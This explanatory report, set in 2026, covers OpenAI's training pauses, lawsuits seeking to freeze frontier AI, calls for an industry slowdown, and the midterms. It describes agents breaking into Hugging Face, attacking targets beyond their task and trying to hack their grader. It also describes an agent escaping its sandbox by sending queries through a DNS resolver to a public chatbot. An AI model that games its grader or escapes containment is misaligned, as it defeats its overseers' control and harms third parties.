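OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, three days before Uthmeier filed Florida's motion, so the motion did not cause it. The pause was the company's second in three months, and both followed incidents in which its agents escaped.

The first pause began in late July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, and was limited. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automated or human grader rewards good results. The company also stopped some research in which models could run code or reach the internet, and restarted it piece by piece. It did not mention stopping pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts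 of text.

Some restrictions lasted longer than two weeks. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model, and would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

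By then OpenAI was introducing stricter barriers between its models and the internet, and a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff were supposed to stop the work if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

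A month later, on 20 September, an agent reached the internet anyway, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. The agent was taking a test of its ability to search for information and was not supposed to have internet access. But it could use a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numeric addresses, and it found a way to send questions through the resolver to a public chatbot. This was trivial compared with breaking into Hugging Face, but the agent had got past defences that OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening.

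OpenAI's response was broader this time: it stopped both training and running its most capable models, and said it would resume only after closing the gap and testing the system further. Condon (2026) adds in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Customers could apparently keep using ChatGPT throughout.

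This pause lasted four weeks. On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with tighter security and no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, less than four weeks after resuming. This didn't break its promise, which was to stop only until its safeguards were ready. It is unclear when OpenAI trained the two models, but it probably did much of the work before the September pause and finished it afterwards. Four weeks is very short for building a frontier model from scratch, and the version number suggests an upgrade of GPT-6 Astra.

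*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. It came out five days after 12 November, the date the nonprofits want to use as their baseline. Under the order they seek, OpenAI could probably have released it only if the company already had a model at least as capable on that date and a judge counted unreleased models.

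Both sides in the Florida case can cite OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI can argue that a court order is unnecessary because it is willing to stop training on its own. Courts are usually wary of this argument because a defendant that stops voluntarily can start again, and OpenAI resumed training while Florida's motion was pending. The failure in September supports Uthmeier's claim that the company cannot regulate itself. The pauses also weaken any claim that stopping is technically impossible, although OpenAI said its summer measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

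### Eight states and self-improving models

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. All these attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, as is Uthmeier.

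The states are copying a strategy that worked against Meta. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued the company over harm to young users, and it settled in August 2026. Like Florida, the eight states rely on consumer protection law. They accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and of hiding dangers such as reinforcing delusions and giving bad medical advice. They also object to what a Fortune headline calls "cyberhacking agents" (*States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

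The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want an order forbidding OpenAI to develop self-improving AI models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Reports differ slightly on how many of the states are asking for this order. Reuters attributes the request to the states' lawsuits in general, while Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) attributes it to "some of the legal demands".

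The request reverses the usual burden of proof. Normally a state has to show that a product is dangerous before a court restricts it, but here OpenAI would have to show that its models are safe before building them. Drug companies face a somewhat similar rule, since they have to prove that a medicine works before selling it. But drug regulators have decades of experience with clinical trials, and nobody has an accepted test for whether an AI model is aligned. If a judge demanded convincing proof, the order might amount to a ban on self-improving models, while OpenAI might meet a weaker standard by submitting its usual safety evaluations.

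Alignment also has more than one definition. OpenAI defines it as making AI systems "behave as intended" and making them "responsive to human oversight". A model could meet that definition by doing whatever OpenAI told it to, even if most people in Idaho or Kansas disapproved. A judge applying the broader standard of "human values" would have to decide whose values count.

OpenAI already does something similar voluntarily. In August it held back its largest training run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The main difference is that the states want OpenAI to answer to a court instead of judging the evidence itself. Their request is milder than the nonprofits' corresponding one, which would forbid even perfectly aligned AI systems from conducting or directing research toward more capable systems.

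The legal basis for the request looks weak. The obvious remedy for misleading consumers is to make the company tell the truth, and perhaps compensate them and make the product safer. The states would have to explain why stopping a kind of research is necessary to protect people from deception. Another problem is that an order from a single state judge would in effect apply everywhere, because OpenAI could change how ChatGPT works for users in Nebraska but can't stop training a model only there.

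The states have eight chances to win, because federal courts cannot group cases from eight different state courts before one judge, as they can with similar federal cases. OpenAI cannot move the cases to federal court on the ground that the parties are citizens of different states, because a state does not count as a citizen of any state. No judge appears to have ruled yet on the request about self-improving models. Pusateri pointed to parental controls and other protections for young users, and repeated that OpenAI wanted rules for the whole industry.

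### The subscribers' antitrust suit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. SpaceXAI is the press's name for SpaceX's AI division, which makes Grok. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) sets out their case.

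The subscribers allege that the companies made their agreement largely in public and mostly on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded that they agreed. They trace the plan to the statement that employees of several AI companies signed in July, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They argue that customers lose when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition.

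The subscribers accept that any of the companies may decide on its own to slow down for safety. But in their view, the companies may not take a "shortcut" and "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among powerful companies controlled its safety. He seems to reason that a company will be more careful if it has to answer for its own choices than if it can hide behind a common policy.

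This follows the structure of American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal statute against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A bakery may decide on its own to raise its prices or bake less bread, but it may not agree with another bakery to do so. The rule also covers agreements about innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled that year. The subscribers can argue that the AI companies are likewise agreeing to withhold better technology, though the car makers were allegedly delaying a safety measure and the AI companies say they are introducing one.

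The companies' best defence is probably that they never agreed on anything definite. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs need facts that suggest an agreement, and rivals behaving alike is not enough. Four executives publicly endorsed the same idea, which is more than parallel behaviour, but it's hard to say what any of them promised to do. OpenAI's conduct since then also helps the defence. It stopped training in September after an accident of its own, started again when it chose, and released a better and cheaper model in November. The subscribers could reply that the model would have been even better without the agreement, but that would be difficult to prove.

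If the subscribers prove an agreement, the companies' good intentions may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. Companies have more freedom to agree on genuine safety standards, so a shared testing procedure would be easier to defend than a shared limit on capability.

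Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate with an exemption from antitrust law. The subscribers object that the companies went ahead without an exemption, though they don't oppose asking for one. None of the defendants had commented by the day after the suit was filed, and it is unclear how far the case has progressed since.

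The Federal Trade Commission could get involved on either side of this dispute, because it enforces both consumer protection and antitrust law. Its known inquiries, in which it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, are about safety. The agency uses such demands to gather evidence, and they are not accusations that either company broke the law.

### Can a company obey all of these orders?

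| Plaintiff | Law | Conduct attacked | Order sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits | California's UCL | Building ever more capable AI; running agents that hack or escape | No systems more capable than those of 12 November; no AI-run research toward such systems |
| Florida | State trade practices act, public nuisance, negligence and other claims | Misleading people about ChatGPT's safety; harming children; failing to control agents | No new models without outside oversight; no ChatGPT for minors |
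| Eight states | State consumer protection laws | Misleading people about ChatGPT's safety; harming users | Changes to ChatGPT; no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned |
| Four subscribers | Federal antitrust law | Agreeing with rivals to slow down | Presumably an end to the agreement |

OpenAI is the only company that all four sets of plaintiffs have sued. If it lost every case, it could probably still obey every order. It would stop building more capable models to comply with the California judge's order and keep its plans private to satisfy the subscribers. Florida and the eight states would allow new models on certain conditions, which OpenAI would not break if it built none.

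The conflict is more likely to appear in the companies' arguments. To defeat the subscribers, OpenAI has to show that it sets its own pace. Against the states, it keeps arguing that rules should cover the whole industry. The two positions are consistent only if the government makes those rules. The companies' opponents can also use the same evidence for opposite purposes, as the nonprofits can use the July statement about competitive pressure to show that no company will stop alone, while the subscribers treat it as the start of a conspiracy.

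Outside oversight could cause a more practical problem with antitrust law. If Florida wins, OpenAI and its rivals would have good reason to want common tests, so that no company gains by choosing a lenient inspector. But designing those tests together would invite another antitrust suit, especially if a model that failed had to be delayed. The companies would face less legal risk if a judge or a public agency wrote the tests.

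A court-ordered freeze would avoid the subscribers' main objection. Each company would have to stop regardless of what its rivals wanted, so there would be no agreement among them for section 1 to forbid. The companies can also lobby together for legal limits on AI. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected joint appeals to government from antitrust claims, including appeals for laws that would reduce competition.

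A settlement would be riskier. If the five companies settled with the nonprofits by jointly accepting a freeze, subscribers could argue that this was the same private agreement with a judge's approval. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), a case about a drug maker that had allegedly paid potential competitors to delay cheaper versions of its product, the Supreme Court held that settling a lawsuit does not automatically protect rivals from antitrust law. Uthmeier's invitation to Altman carries less of this risk, because OpenAI could accept Florida's order without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

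## The companies' own calls for a slowdown and their response to the suit

On 28 July 2026, in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help slow their industry down. The signers included co-founders and chief scientists, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They wanted an international effort to control the pace of development and acknowledged that competition discouraged any one company from slowing down alone.

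Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two AI companies and both preferred a joint slowdown to a race. Anthropic could win customers by continuing at full speed if OpenAI slowed down, and would lose customers by slowing down alone if OpenAI didn't. Anthropic therefore does better by racing in either case. OpenAI reasons the same way, so they end up in a race that neither wanted. An agreement could end the race, but each company would need a way to check that the other was complying, and antitrust law makes such agreements risky.

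Some signers were blunter about the danger. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Alex Zhao, a research scientist there, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

Critics accused the signers of virtue signalling, of naivety about China, and of seeking rules that would benefit their own companies. They also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The prisoner's dilemma is only a partial answer, because it explains why a company would lose by slowing down alone, not why it couldn't do so. OpenAI, acting alone, suspended some of its training twice that summer and autumn. The financial cost of a slowdown would also extend beyond the companies, as Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the US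 stock market depends on expectations about AI.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei signed the July statement, but he had come to this view recently. In January 2026 he called AI an existential risk but thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on. Puel (2026) recounts this in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, the introduction to a Spanish translation of Amodei's next major essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which came out on 12 September.

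Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, which he said was mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than these, could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own forecast, and others in the field would give different ones.

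He wants companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He says explicitly that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
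2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. The US and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei wants evaluators such as METR to examine the training process as well as the finished model, report incidents and check that the company keeps its commitments. Someone who tests only a finished model can't see how fast the company is training the next one, or whether staff skipped a safety step. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

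Dave Karpf, a regular critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks the comparison fails. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company can publish a critical report that may embarrass the company, but cannot order it to stop. The company may also limit what the public learns. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

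Amodei also explains why he did not support a pause in 2023, when many researchers signed an open letter calling for one. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the relevant problems, and he thinks even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

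### The replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis

The heads of three rival developers supported Amodei the same day. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI "will do the same" with embedded evaluators. Elon Musk's entire reply was the phrase that became the blog post's title, and he promised nothing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly, but Huamani does not report a specific commitment from him. The subscribers' antitrust suit does not include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the executives it accuses of joining the plan.

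President Trump rejected the idea within days. By 17 September, Grech writes, neither Altman nor Musk had said anything more in its defence.

Altman and Amodei seemed to disagree about the antitrust waiver. Amodei suggested one that would cover only "certain kinds of safety conversations" and would not require officials to take part in them. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but wanted to start without waiting for a law or an exemption.

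The disagreement is smaller than it looks. OpenAI can let evaluators in without consulting anybody, so it needs no waiver for the first step of Amodei's plan. The waiver matters for the second step, in which competitors would discuss how fast each may go. Altman's remark doesn't explain how they could do that lawfully. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers nevertheless use both men's statements as evidence of a conspiracy.

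### The fight over an antitrust exemption

Before Amodei's essay, Felstead (2026) had already warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated and verified pause, a possibility Anthropic had raised in June. The companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes this exemption as "broad", while Amodei had called the one he proposed "narrow". The difference matters because a waiver for conversations about safety would not necessarily cover an agreement to delay products.

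Senator Josh Hawley refused to grant any exemption because he thought the companies could use it to collude and stifle competition. But other senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. No exemption appears to have become law by early December.

The Trump administration's phrase "moat-digging" comes from business jargon, where a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The combination could benefit the leading companies, which could agree to spend less on the race while strict rules made it expensive for newcomers to enter. But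 a slowdown that bound only the leaders would weaken their position by helping everyone behind them, including Chinese developers, to catch up.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to organise safety talks without one. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, is less hostile to the companies but also thinks they already have more freedom than they suggest. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he says several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

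One established option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. That could work well for shared safety tests or incident reports. It would be less useful for a joint limit on capability, because a letter doesn't stop customers from suing, as some already are. A US exemption also would not resolve the legal question in Europe. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei has nobody there to ask for an equivalent waiver.

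### What had changed by early December

The closest thing to an agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company is to have four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors.

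The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and Mascellino reports no term that limits how fast they may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's message as press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei called the accord only "a start".

The companies kept releasing more capable models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Anthropic announced a new flagship that month in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026). On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). So the kind of progress that had worried Amodei in September was still speeding up his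 competitors' work, and probably Anthropic's too.

The next day Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down in some ways without waiting for the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also reported on his September plan. Embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic's main new measures were these:

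- It put off the start of pretraining for its next models from November until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the models' alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.
- It paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. Since Claude Fable 5.2 had only just come out, the pause either began after that or does not cover every model.
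- It was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to alignment, security and related work, after dozens had moved in earlier months.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is still short compared with the year or two he had hoped a coordinated slowdown would provide. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research, which he expects to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

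Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer version of the 14-day wait on all developers. Under his proposal, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. The rule is meant to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26. Anthropic's present rule therefore has little effect unless new generations start to arrive every few weeks. Researchers could keep using the previous model even during the longer wait.

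Amodei's other proposals are mandatory risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, and a government power to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The last would be a conditional version of the freeze the nonprofits want, since a government agency could stop a particular model only until the company fixed the problem.

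### The defendants' response to the suit

When the nonprofits sued, Meta declined to comment and the other four companies did not immediately respond, Reuters reported. The Associated Press also received no immediate response from any of the five, according to ABC News. It is unclear whether any of them has commented on the suit since.

The companies' silence in court means little so far. Defendants in California civil cases normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the summons and complaint, so no answer was due before mid-December. Anthropic also had reason to be cautious because US securities law restricts what a company may say in public while selling shares.

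Amodei's essay of 30 November comes closest to answering the suit, although Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, does not connect the two. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. The nonprofits would presumably reply that Anthropic should not make that decision.

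Five days after the filing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the rollout of new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The question concerned voluntary slowdowns, and the Chamber did not present it as a comment on the nonprofits' suit. It is unclear whether the Chamber or any other trade association has taken a position on the freeze.

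### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic was preparing to go public throughout this period, having filed confidentially around the beginning of June, when it was valued at $965 billion. Days later it suggested that slower AI development might benefit the world if its competitors worldwide agreed and the agreement could be enforced. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising a product by stressing how dangerously powerful it is.

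A draft of Anthropic's prospectus leaked in September. Basu, citing Reuters, reports that in it Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An amended S-1 followed on 10 November. The shares began trading less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay, so the sale went ahead after the nonprofits had sued.

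The nonprofits quote the amended filing's warning that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance works because most customers have no accident in a given year, and their premiums pay for the few who do. A disaster that struck millions of people at once could exhaust the insurers' money. For investors, this means Anthropic might have to bear losses it could not insure, which might bankrupt it.

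The warning could also matter in court because judges usually grant an injunction only when money would not be an adequate remedy. If neither Anthropic nor any insurer could pay for a catastrophe, compensation would be worth little, which is a good argument for acting beforehand. But Anthropic was describing how large the damage might be, not saying that a catastrophe was likely, which the nonprofits still have to show. A judge might also hesitate to punish a company for a warning that securities law encourages it to give.

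In the same amended filing, Anthropic also admitted that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, though it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. This may support the nonprofits' claim about recursive self-improvement more than the insurance warning does, because it concerns something Anthropic itself expects to happen soon.

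Altman said in September that OpenAI, by contrast, would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay would not leave it short of money to train models.

### Good faith or an admission?

The more generous reading is that the companies mean what they say but can do little alone. They asked for laws that would bind them and for permission to coordinate, but met resistance from Hawley, the Federal Trade Commission's chair and the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI have also accepted real delays. Postponing a new model or moving senior researchers off the work that brings in customers would be odd if the companies were using talk of danger only as advertising.

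Karpf does not think sincerity settles the matter. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the dangers worse, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time. In his newsletter, he adds that Amodei was very worried but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Anthropic could answer that it needs the money to stay at the frontier, where it has the most influence over how others behave. Amodei makes the same argument about commercial success in general, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is allowed to weigh its stated mission against shareholders' profits, but its new shareholders will presumably expect growth.

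The evidence of good faith also differs between the defendants. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given something up, while Musk gave up nothing with his three words, and neither Google nor Meta is known to have delayed a model because of Amodei's proposal. Good faith is not a complete defence for any of them, because plaintiffs can win under the UCL without proving bad faith.

Anthropic's delay is awkward for both sides. It suggests that the company's concern is genuine, but it also shows that a leading developer can slow down without a waiver, a treaty or a promise from its rivals. Companies that say competition leaves them no choice now have to explain why a developer could wait six weeks but not six months. Amodei would probably answer that the leading companies are only a few months apart. A court order against all five would remove much of the worry about falling behind, at least among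 American companies, so their case against a freeze has to rest mainly on China and on the difference between slowing down and stopping.

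## The midterm elections and what they changed

Congress would have to pass a law to create Amodei's proposed waiting period and to give the government the power he wants it to have to block dangerous models. On 3 November 2026 voters elected a very different Congress from the one sitting when he wrote. Democrats will have at least 260 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount* (2026), an Associated Press report of 3 December. Runoffs for two Louisiana seats on 12 December could raise that total to 262. In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 of 100 seats, including two held by senators who only caucus with the party, according to Hanson's *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (2026). They gained nine seats in the Senate and at least 45 in the House.

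Reports from election week give different numbers because the count took a month. The Associated Press called Alaska's Senate race on 17 November. It did not call a House seat in southern Minnesota until 3 December, after a recount that the Democrat won by 317 votes out of about 325,000.

The new majorities take over on 3 January 2027. When the four nonprofits sued on 12 November, and still in early December, Republicans ran both houses and decided which bills came to a vote and which witnesses committees called.

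### What the AI super PACs bought

AI investors and executives had tried to influence who was elected to this Congress, mainly through super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It cannot give money to candidates, so it usually buys its own advertisements.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) explains that two rival networks did the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm together, gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife also gave large sums. Public First, which gets much of its support from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Both networks have one arm for each party. The nonprofits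 treat OpenAI and Anthropic as participants in the same reckless race, but money linked to the two companies went to opposite sides of the regulation debate.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. On election night, White's *Election results* put super PAC money in the general election alone at $112 million, but that total includes money from the cryptocurrency industry.

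The biggest fight was in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, more than it spent on any other race. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future appears to have gained little beyond Bores's defeat, since Lasher held similar views, and Public First may be able to work with him.

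In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Spending on a safe seat can earn the goodwill of someone who will be in Congress anyway, even if it changes no votes. It also raises a network's win rate, which then overstates how well the network persuades voters. White's figures for the primaries, where AI and crypto super PACs together got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, probably have the same flaw.

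South Carolina was the exception. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million there, nearly half of the network's general-election spending, to support Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) puts the AI money behind Graham at $4.5 million. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who defeated Graham, ran advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline" and accusing her of caring more about promoting the president's data center than about the cost of living.

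The money did not save Graham. It is harder to say whether it hurt her, because Republicans also lost in places where AI super PACs played no comparable part. Democrats won a Senate seat in Texas and their first in Kansas since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). With a swing that large, Graham might have lost even if the AI industry had stayed out of her race.

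Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer, Shakeel Hashim (2026) likewise writes that super PACs favouring safety won big. But Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. The candidates' party seems to have mattered more than their position on AI, since Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's if voters had been choosing between the two networks' policies.

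The election may still change how members of Congress behave. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with around $100 million, and legislators had reason to fear that it could oppose them in a primary. It has just over $20 million left and has lost the only competitive general-election race it entered. Hashim expects members to be less afraid of it. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

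Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars during the cycle, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton. That is roughly six times what the AI super PACs spent, though the exact amount was still uncertain in election week. His spending is best considered separately from theirs. Although he runs one of the companies the nonprofits sued, he also has interests in cars, rockets and government contracts, and his spending was part of a much broader effort to keep Republicans in power. Digital Journal's *Big money flops as Democrats sweep US Congress* (2026), an AFP report, treats the Republican rout as a defeat for Musk too, but that defeat is weak evidence of what voters think of frontier models.

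### The votes on data centers

In ten states, some voters decided directly on local ballot measures about data centers, the buildings full of computers in which companies train and run their AI models. Voters chose restrictions in 40 of 41 measures, according to the best available count, which Stan reported two days after the election. A month later, the Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) likewise wrote in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that limits had won in all but one of more than 40 measures. Earlier reports of "over 30" or "at least 38" successful measures probably reflect incomplete counts. Local officials ran these votes separately, so there may be no official national total.

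The 40-to-1 result is striking, but it doesn't show how the country as a whole would vote. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that most voters had no data-center question on their ballot. Such questions tend to come up where a company wants to build and the neighbours have organised against it, so opponents could be expected to do well.

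Opposing data centers also helped Democrats running for higher office, or at least did not stop them from winning. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all popular places to build them. Gina Hinojosa, who unseated Greg Abbott in Texas, campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new ones. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data-center capacity.

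People can oppose a data center because it might raise their electricity bills or because they don't want to live next to it, and still use ChatGPT every day, so none of this amounts to a vote to stop frontier models. In a panel discussion published as *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society said it was unclear whether voters mostly wanted lower utility bills or broader measures against the power of big technology companies.

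The two policies also have different effects. If a county banned data centers, OpenAI could still train a more capable model in the buildings it already has, or on computers rented in another state or country. If the nonprofits won their freeze, OpenAI could not build a more capable model anywhere, but it could keep building data centers to serve customers of its existing models. A resident worried about noise would prefer the county ban, while someone worried about loss of control would prefer the freeze.

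Local bans could still slow frontier development as a side effect, because companies need enormous computing power to train and test new models. If moratoria did affect 45 percent of planned expansion, they could matter more than many AI safety laws. But the delay would depend on where companies had planned to build and how easily they could build elsewhere. It would affect medical software and ordinary cloud services as well as the most dangerous models.

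### Did AI decide the election?

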